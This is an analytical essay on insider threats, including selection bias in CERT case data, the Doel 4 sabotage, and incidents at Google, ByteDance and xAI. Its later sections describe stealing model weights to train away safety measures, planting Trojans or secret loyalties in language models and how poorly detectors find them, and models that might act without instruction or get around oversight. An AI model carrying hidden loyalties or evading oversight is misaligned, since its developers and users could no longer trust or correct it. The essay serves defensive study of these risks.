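The main strength of this test is its real background activity. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise the many studies that rely on CERT's synthetic dataset, in which harmless employees act at random according to set probabilities. Real employees are more varied and less predictable, so a detector that raises few false alarms on the simulated logs may raise many more in a large company. Even on the simulated logs, published false-positive rates are often around 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day at a company that logs 10 million events daily. The criticism is convincing whether or not Facade works as well as its developers report. But the public datasets lack the information that Facade needs, so nobody can use them to compare it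 directly with other detectors.

The volunteers who played the attackers were less realistic than the background activity. They had permission, no grievance and nothing to lose. They were told to seek information outside their normal work, which is the behaviour Facade was designed to detect. Most of the intellectual property thieves in CERT's cases took material from their own area, so the results do not carry over to them. The test also did not cover sabotage, because none of the volunteers tried to destroy anything.

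Kantchelian and colleagues also report that, within weeks of its launch, Facade uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected. That is more direct evidence that it works on real intruders, although it comes from the company that built the system. Few employers could copy Facade, because it learns from billions of events and a detailed record of who works with whom. Many of the companies in the sabotage study had 100 employees or fewer, and they would probably achieve more by changing the passwords and keeping a backup out of the administrator's reach.

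## How often insiders succeed, and what prosecuted cases leave out

When Google tested Facade, its engineers knew how many people were playing the intruder and what each of them had done. Nobody has that information about real insiders. Case collections start with people who got caught, so they leave out insiders who failed early and those who succeeded undetected. How often insiders seem to succeed depends on which of these groups is missing and on what counts as success.

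### Four meanings of success

An insider can succeed in four senses: he does the harm, nobody notices it for a time, nobody ever identifies him, or nobody ever punishes him. A fired administrator who wipes a server and confesses an hour later has succeeded only in the first sense. A spy needs his thefts to stay unnoticed for years, while a saboteur who wants revenge may want the damage to be noticed. The 2005 sabotage study gives very different results for the four senses.

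| Meaning of success | Result in the 2005 study |
|---|---|
| The insider did the harm | 81% of organisations lost money; 75% had their operations disrupted |
| Nobody noticed for a time | No general figure for the delay |
| Nobody ever identified the insider | 0%, because every case had to have a known insider |
| Nobody ever punished the insider | 10% faced no criminal charges; about a fifth had no conviction |

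Most of the saboteurs clearly did harm. Keeney and colleagues reported blocked sales, network outages and, for 28% of the organisations, damage to their reputation. Financial losses ranged from $500 to "tens of millions of dollars", but 19% of the organisations lost no money and another 42% lost $20,000 or less.

It is harder to judge whether the insiders achieved what they wanted, because 35% set out to harm particular people and a quarter to damage the organisation's reputation, and a dollar figure measures little of either kind of harm.

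Punishment was often light. Courts put 71% of the insiders they dealt with on probation or supervised release and sent 42% to prison or jail, for an average of 12 months. If success means staying out of prison, probably more than half of the 49 insiders succeeded.

Keeney and colleagues also found that 85% of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences might be. That figure may not hold for saboteurs in general. Someone who thinks carefully about prison is more likely to give up the idea, or to take enough care that investigators never find him, and in either case he would not be in the study.

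### Why nine in ten faced charges

The 90% who faced charges do not show how often sabotage in general ends in court. The researchers found their cases in news reports, Secret Service investigations and court databases, and the last two sources contain only cases that had already reached a police agency or a court. Victims had notified law enforcement in 96% of the cases and filed a civil lawsuit in the other 4%, so the sample contained virtually no employers who had dealt with the matter on their own.

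The way such a sample is selected makes a high charging rate likely, so the rate is a poor measure of how often insiders are charged in general. The 10% who escaped charges may be more informative, because someone had usually told the police about them. The city employee who deleted files before the new finance director arrived was one of them.

### Seven filters

An incident has to pass through several stages before it enters a dataset. In an invented example, a database administrator at a freight company is angry about his pay and alters a few delivery addresses every week.

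An insider can be prosecuted only after someone discovers the harm. If an employee steals parcels, customers will complain that they are missing, but nobody would complain if he had only copied the customer list.

The company then has to recognise the harm as deliberate. Wrong addresses look like a software fault or careless typing, and a patient administrator can keep them rare enough to avoid suspicion. The administrator at the defence manufacturer moved the critical software onto one server, which was similarly hard to recognise as sabotage.

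The third filter is attribution, or working out who did it. If four administrators share one account, the logs may show only that one of them made the changes. Keeney and colleagues cited the 2004 E-Crime Watch Survey, in which 30% of respondents could not tell whether insiders or outsiders were responsible for an electronic crime or intrusion.

Next, the company has to report him. It may prefer to dismiss him quietly, because customers would learn from a prosecution that an employee had deliberately misdirected their parcels. Keeney and colleagues listed fear of bad publicity among the reasons for under-reporting, along with too little damage and too little evidence.

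A prosecutor or a civil court then has to take the case. It also has to receive enough publicity for researchers to find it in a news report or a searchable court record, and the file has to contain enough detail for them to code it. A lack of detail was one reason CERT left about 60 cases out of its 2009 analysis.

If 70% of cases passed each of the seven filters, only about 8% (0.7⁷) would reach the dataset. The real rates are unknown and surely differ between kinds of case. Large, noisy and simple incidents are more likely to pass at nearly every stage, as are those by someone the employer already suspected.

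### What victims tell surveys

CERT's researchers knew that case files could not measure how common insider incidents were. In 2004 they started a yearly survey to estimate their frequency, working with the Secret Service and *CSO*, a magazine for security managers, according to *Appendix C. CyberSecurity Watch Survey* in The CERT Guide to Insider Threats. The survey was first called E-Crime Watch, and later the CyberSecurity Watch Survey and the State of Cybercrime Survey.

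The surveys record how victims responded, including those who never called the police. In CSO's *2010 CyberSecurity Watch Survey* (2010), respondents handled an average of 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or law enforcement. If that figure were right, only 28 of every 100 known incidents would go any further. Even if 90% of those led to charges, the charging rate among incidents that employers know about would be only about 25%.

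The 72% figure also has faults. The survey's organisers emailed invitations to *CSO*'s readers and to members of the Secret Service's Electronic Crimes Task Forces, and 523 people answered. The published margin of error of four percentage points covers only chance variation in a random sample, but these respondents selected themselves. The figure could be too low if members of a police task force are unusually willing to report crimes, or too high if security managers who read a trade magazine notice more minor incidents than other employers do. Many respondents were probably estimating, because only 49% took part in decisions about referring possible electronic crimes to the police.

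The 72% also depends on what counted as an incident. According to CSO, one of the most common insider incidents was accidental exposure of private information, which few employers would report to the police. If the 72% includes such accidents, the share of deliberate sabotage that employers handle internally could be much lower.

Averages from this survey can also mislead. Organisations that had experienced a security event attributed an average of 26% of their events to insiders, but the median was 1%. Most therefore attributed few or none of their events to insiders, while a minority attributed a large share to them. A few respondents could skew the average share handled internally in the same way.

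Later surveys give a similar picture but are no more precise. Proofpoint, a security vendor, reported that 75% of participants in one of them handled insider events internally. Channel Insider, a trade publication, cited the same percentage from the 2014 survey as the share of insider crimes that victims did not report, and said weak evidence kept those crimes out of court. A share of participants is not a share of crimes, and an employer with plenty of evidence may still prefer to keep quiet. It is worth checking the original question before repeating the figure.

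*2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), from CERT's parent institute, SEI, covers about 400 organisations. They still tended to resolve insider incidents in-house, although slightly more had involved outside parties than the year before. Of these organisations, 31% said they could not identify the person behind an incident, and a quarter said they lacked enough information to take legal action. Victims therefore often fail to identify the culprit, which a collection of solved cases cannot show. The percentages count organisations, so they don't give the share of incidents that goes unsolved.

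All these surveys also miss the harm that victims never discover. Ted DeZabala of Deloitte, which sponsored the 2010 survey, believed that most cybercrimes go unreported because nobody detects them. He may be right, but his firm had a commercial interest in saying so, and a survey of victims cannot test the claim.

It seems safe to conclude that employers do not report to the police many, and probably most, of the insider incidents they know about. The surveys do not support a more exact estimate, especially for serious sabotage.

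### How the mix of cases changes

The filters remove some kinds of case more often than others, so the resulting dataset is unrepresentative as well as small.

Suppose there are 1,000 insider incidents, 300 of them angry sabotage and 700 quiet theft. If 30% of the sabotage cases and 5% of the thefts reach court, a dataset of every court case will contain 90 acts of sabotage and 35 thefts. Sabotage makes up 72% of the dataset (90 of 125) but only 30% of the incidents. A reader who assumed the dataset was representative would greatly overestimate how common sabotage is relative to theft, even if the researchers coded every case correctly.

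This result doesn't require a large bias at any one filter. With five filters between the harm and the court, sabotage cases would need to pass each one about 79% of the time and theft cases about 55%.

The distortion is easy to correct if the relative chance of reaching court is known. In this example, sabotage is six times as likely as theft to get there, so dividing the dataset's ratio of sabotage to theft (90 to 35, or about 2.6) by six gives the true ratio (300 to 700, or about 0.43). For real insiders the relative chance is unknown, and the corrected ratio depends heavily on it.

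| Sabotage's chance of reaching court, compared with theft's | True share of sabotage if the dataset shows 72% |
|---|---|
| The same | 72% |
| 3 times as high | 46% |
| 6 times as high | 30% |
| 12 times as high | 18% |

Some evidence suggests that real data are skewed the same way. Among organisations in CSO's 2010 survey that had experienced a security event, 16% reported insider theft of intellectual property and 10% reported insider sabotage. In 2011, CERT's case database had more sabotage cases (134) than thefts of intellectual property (84). The comparison is rough, since the survey counted organisations rather than incidents and CERT chose which cases to collect. The survey may also understate insider theft of intellectual property, because about a quarter of the respondents didn't know whether they had suffered it.

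Studying one type of crime at a time removes this problem, but not the bias within each type. An employer whose server has been wiped will probably first suspect someone it recently fired. Suppose 200 of 300 saboteurs were openly angry, and 40% of them reach court but only 10% of the others do. The dataset will then contain 90 saboteurs, of whom 80, or 89%, were openly angry, even though angry people make up only 67% of all the saboteurs.

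In the 2005 study, 85% of the insiders held a grievance. That figure may be too high if calm saboteurs were less likely to be suspected, but it may also be accurate, since the study has no information on how many of them escaped suspicion.

### Failures are missing too

Case files leave out insiders who escaped detection, but they also leave out some who failed, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the files suggest. The rules of the 2005 study allowed it to include attempts, but an administrator who gives up when his old password no longer works is unlikely to appear in a court record, as is an engineer whose manager persuades him to delete the files he copied.

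Suppose the example also included 500 foiled attempts, none of which reached court. Two-thirds of the 1,500 attempts would then have ended in harm, and 875 of the 1,000 insiders who did harm would never have reached court. The dataset contains only insiders who did harm and were taken to court, so it overstates how often insiders succeed in causing harm and understates how often they avoid prosecution.

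The two gaps also affect how competent insiders seem. Leaving out foiled attempts makes insiders look more capable than they are if those attempts were mostly clumsy, while leaving out undetected insiders makes them look less capable if those insiders were mostly careful. There is no good reason to assume these effects cancel out.

### Doel 4

Occasionally, an act of sabotage becomes famous even though nobody knows who did it. On 5 August 2014, the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium shut down automatically. Someone had opened a valve by hand and drained the oil that lubricated the plant's steam turbine, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The valve was meant to empty the oil quickly into an emergency reservoir in case of fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on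 terrorism*.

The turbine ran dry and seized. It was in the non-nuclear part of the plant and the reactor was unharmed, but Doel 4 stayed offline until about the end of the year. An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million, while Galindo, in *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*, put the cost at more than €100 million. The Belgian broadcaster BRF put the repairs and the outage together at almost €140 million. Even the lowest estimate would make it one of the most expensive cases in the 2005 study.

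Investigators concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. They had little other evidence. No camera covered the valve, and the badge system was poor. A witness described a white man in dark clothes and glasses or safety goggles. More than five years after the sabotage, police published a composite portrait, and dozens of people called with tips. By 2021 the investigating magistrate had closed the inquiry without charging anyone, and federal prosecutors still had to decide whether "objections" against certain people justified sending them to a criminal court.

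The saboteur did the harm and, as of 2021, had been neither identified nor punished. The harm was not hidden, since the reactor shut down the same day. The case passed the first two filters easily but stopped at attribution. CERT's corpus includes only cases with a conviction or a finding of liability, so it would exclude this one even if it had happened in the United States.

A coder could still record the method used at Doel and the weaknesses that made it possible, since both are clear. For example, the plant introduced a two-person rule for strategic areas only after the sabotage. But the coder could not answer the questions about grievance, past behaviour or motive. Investigators took terrorism seriously, but they also found locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down, which could equally be the work of an angry employee. Even the conclusion that it was an inside job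 is based on who could have reached the valve, and no court has tested it.

The case shows that even a seven-year investigation of a very costly attack may not identify a culprit, though one case is not enough to estimate how often sabotage goes unsolved. A quiet theft from a small company would receive far less attention.

### What the cases can still establish

CERT's researchers preferred real cases to surveys and simulated data. One reason, Gardner and colleagues argued, was that twenty years of collecting cases had given them "known and agreed-on insider attacks".

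Requiring a legal finding makes a collection of cases less representative, but also less likely to include innocent people. A dataset of *suspected* spies compiled in 1999 might well have included Brian Kelley, the CIA officer whom the FBI investigated for Hanssen's crimes.

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The software engineer in the 2005 study, for example, deleted files after his employer had fired him, using a connection that stayed open after his account was closed. A security manager can act on that without knowing how common it is. But a share of the cases can't be treated as a share of all insiders, or as the chance that an attack will succeed.

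The main findings so far therefore hold up to different degrees.

| Finding | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Former staff can attack through open accounts and shared passwords | Yes, as a route. The share of attacks that use it is uncertain. |
| Simple methods can do serious damage | Yes. Attacks too subtle to look deliberate are missing, so the share that are simple is probably too high. |
| Most saboteurs have a grievance (85%) | Partly. Grievances can lead to sabotage, but employers probably suspect angry people first. |
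| Most saboteurs worry someone beforehand (80%) | Only for known saboteurs. It doesn't give the chance that a worrying employee will attack. |
| Most thieves of intellectual property can already open what they take | Probably. Authorised copying is the hardest kind to notice, so the missing thefts may well be similar. |
| About half of these thieves steal around the time they leave | Only for known thieves. Companies have more reason to check people who leave, so thieves who stay are easier to miss. |
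| System administrators rarely steal intellectual property | No. They may just be better at hiding it. |
| Some spies last for decades | Yes. Averages based on caught spies leave out those who were never found. |
| Between a fifth and a third of cases involve several insiders | No, as a general rate. Large groups may be easier to discover, and many of the cases came from collections of unusually complex crimes. |
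| Logs help to identify most saboteurs (70%) | Only for solved cases. The chance of solving a new case could be much lower. |
| Nine in ten saboteurs face charges | No. The figure mainly reflects where the researchers looked. |

The direction of each bias is inferred, and some of these inferences could be wrong. For example, former employees who log in from home leave records that a colleague at an unlocked computer does not, so investigators may solve more of their cases. But an employer may assume that an attack over the internet came from a stranger. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the true share of attacks by former staff could be above or below the 59% in the 2005 study.

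### Better ways to count

A survey of victims is more useful if the sample is random. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used a stratified random sample for its National Computer Security Survey, dividing businesses into groups and drawing at random from each. More than 8,000 businesses took part. The design was meant to produce estimates for the whole country and for each industry, which a survey of magazine readers cannot do. The survey also separated sabotage from theft of intellectual property.

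A similar survey about insiders could help measure how often victims identify a suspect and how often they call the police. It could also count some of the attempts that were stopped before they did harm. The answers would still depend on what businesses were willing to admit, and they would leave out thefts that businesses hadn't discovered.

Random audits could find some of that hidden harm. A company with 2,000 privileged users might choose 200 at random each year and examine their logins, file copies and account changes in depth. If the audit found one thief, the best estimate would be ten among the 2,000, but a standard 95% range would run from one to about 55. If the audit found none, the company could conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 30.

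Random reviews of access records work well for detecting repeated theft, because each act may leave another trace. Such reviews of the FBI's search records might have caught Hanssen looking up his own name.

Audits are much worse at measuring sabotage, which is rarer and often leaves no evidence until it happens. If five people in a workforce of 10,000 will later commit sabotage, an audit of 1,000 people would include an average of 0.5 of them, who might not have done anything yet. An audit also fails if the person being audited can alter the records, so someone else has to keep a copy.

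The organisers of an authorised test attack know about every attempt, including those that nobody else notices. Respondents to CSO's 2010 survey ranked regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, first among measures for deterring criminals. But that ranking was an opinion about deterrence, and testers who start outside the network learn little about insiders. A better test would give a trusted employee ordinary access and a harmless file to copy, without telling the security team.

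Such tests are harder to arrange for sabotage, because completing one would damage the company's systems. A company can instead stop one step earlier and check whether a former employee's password still works, or whether one administrator can delete both the data and the backups. These inexpensive checks show whether a particular route is open, but not how many people want to use it.

A company can estimate how much theft goes unnoticed by combining test results with the number of real thefts it discovers. If 30 volunteers try to copy files and the company notices nine of them, its estimated chance of noticing is 30%. If it also discovers six real thefts that year, dividing six by 0.3 gives an estimate of 20 thefts, 14 of them unnoticed. With only 30 tests, the chance of noticing could plausibly be from 15% to 49%, which puts the total between about 12 and 41.

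The calculation also assumes that real thieves are as easy to notice as volunteers, who have permission and little reason to be careful. If real thieves are only half as easy to notice, the six discoveries represent about 40 thefts instead of 20. More tests with the same kind of volunteer would not reveal the error.

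## Insider incidents at AI companies

Few insider incidents at AI companies are public, and only one of the main cases has led to a criminal trial. In that case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer, of stealing confidential files about Google's AI data centres. Most of the public information about incidents at ByteDance and xAI comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose. No one took a frontier AI model in any of these cases. The older research could not cover the ways such a theft would differ from the theft of designs or customer lists.

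### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the data centres' chips, machines and software. Prosecutors alleged that he copied more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, but at the trial they put the number at more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade secrets concerned the equipment and software for training and running large models, rather than the models themselves.

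Less than a month after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company. His motive seems to have been ambition; The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, described a man who dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur.

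Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier copying, begun 19 months before.

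The records that exposed Ding's earlier copying had existed for some time before anyone had a reason to search them, as had the FBI's records of Hanssen's computer searches. Google was already using its Facade detector, but the indictment describes no alert about Ding before December 2023, perhaps because the files he copied were part of his normal work.

### What the courts have decided

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

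The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates probably mattered because much of the indictment's evidence about the government, including an application to a state talent programme and slides that quoted Chinese policy, comes from November and December 2023, after most of the copying.

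On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The case was still open in October 2026. That month the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three related companies.

| Claim | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ding stole trade secrets from Google | A jury convicted him and the judge upheld the verdict. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. |
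| He knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government | The judge overturned the jury's verdict. The Justice Department is appealing, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). |
| He meant to use the files for his company | The defence disputed this at trial. His lawyer said he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). |
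| MiraclePlus financed Zhisuan | The State Department says it did. MiraclePlus denies it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. |

### How well the theft patterns fit Ding

Like most of the thieves in CERT's samples, Ding took material that he was authorised to open. If his lawyer is right that he did nothing with it, he resembles the Entitled Independents who took information in case they ever needed it. Founding a company with a related product is more typical of an Ambitious Leader, but there is no sign that he recruited anyone to copy files. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days while Ding was in China, and told Google that Ding had asked for this. This helped hide his absence, but it was collusion in the theft only if the colleague knew about it, which the indictment does not allege.

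The timing of Ding's thefts doesn't fit the CERT cases well. About half of the thieves in those cases stole around the time they left, whereas Ding started 19 months before he resigned and, it seems, before the first emails about a new job. A researcher classifying the case who knew only about the December 2023 upload would have recorded a typical theft in the last month of employment.

Even the judge described Ding's theft in ways that are hard to reconcile. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his August ruling as calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. He may have had different parts of Ding's conduct in mind, but, as with Levandowski, a researcher's coding of the case would depend on which record they had.

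### ByteDance, xAI and other cases

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online estimates of the damage were greatly exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that the company was suing him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The accusation comes from his former employer and should be treated as unproven.

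If the accusation is true, the case looks like sabotage by a technical insider who still had authorised access. Some Chinese reports said the intern was unhappy about how his team shared out computing resources, which would be a familiar kind of workplace grievance. But these reports were second-hand, and ByteDance published little about how it identified him or what he had done before. Too little is known to test CERT's model of growing disgruntlement. Training runs also fail for many innocent reasons, so a company may take a long time to suspect sabotage.

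The incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is text that a developer adds to every conversation to tell the model how to behave. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who he said had made the change without asking, thinking it would help.

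In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation and got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not name the person or give a motive, and it announced no legal action.

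Neither change fits the older patterns well. Nobody stole anything, and if Babuschkin's account is correct, the employee in February meant to help the company. The May change may have been a political act, an attempt to embarrass xAI, or something else. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa in public, which led to speculation about who had wanted the change, but no public evidence shows that he or another executive ordered it. As in most of the 2005 sabotage cases, people outside the security staff noticed the effects first.

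xAI was also on the other side of a more conventional dispute. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material about Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI. If that is true, it is close to CERT's picture of a theft at departure.

Ding's trial is the clearest case from 2026. The Next Web also reports that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was charged over exports to China. Those two cases concern where hardware went, so they provide little evidence about insiders with access to a model.

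### A model can be copied whole

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer. Ding's files, by contrast, described chips and software that a company would still have had to build.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer loses all control over a model once its weights are stolen. Whoever has the weights can train away the safety measures, and the developer can no longer monitor use or cut off an account. Revoking the thief's access, the obvious remedy in many of the sabotage cases, has no effect on a copy already taken.

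### Altered behaviour may be hard to see

Users could see within hours that something was wrong with Grok, and a system prompt is ordinary text that an engineer can read. Changes to a model's weights are much harder to inspect. A person with access to training could in principle give a model a Trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, or a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

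IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme from 2020 to find out how well such changes can be detected. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Research teams built detectors, and separate teams altered models and tested the detectors on them, so the testers knew the right answers.

The two best methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but its performance fell sharply on large models, where the traces of a Trojan become too small to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, but it needs much more computing power. Methods that worked on image models often failed on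 language models.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because they have so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also found that nobody can yet remove a Trojan and be certain the model is clean.

Their programme focused on organisations that get a finished model from someone else and cannot see how it was trained. A developer checking its own staff's work should find this easier because it has the training data, the code and a record of who changed what. That advantage disappears if the insider can alter those records, as some of the saboteurs did.

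Sabotage is also harder to prove because models sometimes develop "natural" Trojans by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these like deliberate ones. An investigator who finds a hidden behaviour in a model may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone put it there, let alone who.

### What an internal model adds

Employees can often use a company's newest model before anyone else. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws, available inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also have access to "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the usual safety filters.

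Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that AI models make the traditional insider threat worse in two ways. A model is a valuable target for theft or sabotage, and an insider can also use it to do more harm. They are most concerned about sabotage of AI research, theft of model weights, and direct misuse of a model for something like a large cyberattack or a biological weapon.

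A powerful internal model helps an insider more when the aim is beyond one person's skill or time. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study used simple means, and a better tool would have added little to the damage done by someone who could already delete the only copy of the company's software. The added risk also depends on how far the internal model is ahead of what anyone can buy, which is why Delaney and colleagues want companies to compare their internal models with those on the market. If a rival releases an equally capable model the next month, an insider gains much less from privileged access, unless perhaps it includes versions without filters.

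Internal models also make attribution harder. If a model that can change code and run commands causes harm, the logs may show only the model's user account. Investigators would have to establish whether an employee instructed it, someone altered it earlier, or it acted without instruction. CERT's researchers never faced that question because a person caused the harm in all their cases.

### RAND's security levels and what developers say now

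RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the usual starting point for work on protecting models from theft. It identified 38 routes an attacker might take and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Among other measures, the report recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running an insider-threat programme.

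In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind later used RAND's levels to describe the security it recommends for its models. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external".

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said that "sophisticated insiders" remained outside the scope of ASL-3, the company's security standard for more dangerous models, because stopping them would take security investments beyond what the company had achieved. Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a state's intelligence service, a description that fits Ames and Hanssen. It is less clear whether the term covers a skilled engineer with routine access to the weights and no outside help.

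Admitting the gap is more useful than claiming to have closed it. Intelligence agencies with far more intrusive vetting failed for years to stop such insiders, so a company that claimed it could stop them would need strong evidence.

### Reporting on insiders

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text, require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. Their passages on internal use mention models that get around oversight, but not employees who do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only companies that sign it, explicitly requires protection against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

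Because these rules leave companies wide discretion, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format that sorts the evidence on insiders into means, motive and opportunity.

| Factor | What companies should report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more an insider could do with the internal model than with public ones; whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules; how many people the company has flagged |
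| Opportunity | How many people can use, retrain or copy each model, or use versions with fewer filters; logging; approval by several people; tests that simulate an insider |

The figures on opportunity would probably be the most useful. They are easy to check, and a regulator could learn from them, for example, that 12 people can copy the weights at one company and 600 at another. The figures on motive are harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees, together with thorough vetting, as evidence of safety, but a company that never looks for worrying behaviour will also flag very few people.

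One recommendation is that companies give the section on insiders to regulators in confidence, since a published list of defences could help an insider avoid them. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether a company's claims are true, and a regulator may not have the expertise to do so either.

### Has an executive done it?

No public case appears to show an executive secretly using a frontier model to gain personal power. Ding was an engineer with a start-up, the person accused at ByteDance was an intern, and nobody has shown that an executive was responsible for the changes to Grok.

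This absence of public cases is weak evidence that no attempts have occurred. In a hypothetical example, 100 executives have each had enough control over a frontier model for three years, or 300 person-years in total. If every attempt became public, seeing none would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 1% per executive per year. If only one attempt in ten became public, it would rule out only rates above about 10%, or some 30 attempts in total.

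The chance of an attempt becoming public could easily be lower than one in ten, because it would have to pass the same filters as other insider incidents, and the people who could report it may work for the executive. The Grok incidents show that the public may learn little even when the effects are visible. Models capable enough to be worth misusing in this way are also very recent, and the long-serving spies went uncaught for longer than these models have existed.

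Journalists, regulators and former employees watch these companies closely, so the lack of a case is some evidence that such attempts are not both frequent and clumsy. It is much weaker evidence about rare or careful attempts, and no evidence about what executives will do when the models are more powerful.

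## Does the grievance pattern fit executives who seek power?

There is no public case of an executive secretly using a frontier model to gain power, so anyone who wants to know what warning signs to expect has to rely on research about other people. The sabotage studies are the obvious source, but most of the people in them worked for someone else and were angry, and many had just lost their jobs, so their pattern may not fit an executive.

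1. Most documented saboteurs were subordinates with a grievance, often after losing their job.
2. The warning signs that researchers recorded largely express that grievance.
3. An executive who seeks power need have no grievance, and has lost no access.
4. Therefore the absence of those signs is little evidence that an executive is harmless.

The conclusion does not follow from the third premise. "Need have no grievance" means only that a contented power-seeker is possible, while the conclusion depends on how common such people are. Suppose, using invented figures, that one executive in 100 is planning to misuse a model and that 5% of the rest show the signs anyway.

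| Share of plotting executives who show the signs | Chance that an executive without the signs is plotting |
|---|---|
| 80%, as among the saboteurs | 0.2% |
| 42.5%, if half have a grievance and behave like the saboteurs, and half behave like harmless executives | 0.6% |
| 5%, the same as harmless executives | 1% |

In the first row, a clean record cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was, but in the last row it makes no difference. The argument therefore depends on facts about motive and behaviour, and each premise needs checking against the cases.

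### Insiders who were not angry

Grievances are typical of insider sabotage but not of insider crime in general. In the 2005 study of sabotage, 85% of the insiders had a grievance, and dismissal was the most common trigger. But Aldrich Ames started spying because he was in debt, and few of CERT's Ambitious Leaders had shown any dissatisfaction with their jobs.

Fraud fits the premise badly too. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 45% of the perpetrators had some trouble at work before or during the fraud. Poor performance reviews and fear of losing the job each came up in 12% of cases, a refused raise or promotion in 11%, and job loss in 7%. Examiners knew of no such trouble in the other 55%. Some of these perpetrators may have had private resentments, but some people who get a poor review don't hold it against anyone.

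The sabotage figure may be too high, because employers tend to suspect angry people first. Even if Whitty and colleagues are right that thieves of intellectual property tend to be charming rather than disgruntled, charm would be a poor warning sign. The thieves' average score for cynicism and manipulation fell within the top 26% of the general population, so roughly one person in four would score at least as high.

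These objections weaken the first premise but support the conclusion. If many ordinary insiders were never angry, calm behaviour is weak evidence of innocence at any rank. The objections do rule out the broader claim that the case research is irrelevant to executives, since the thieves and spies include people who wanted money, status or a company of their own.

### Signs that don't depend on anger

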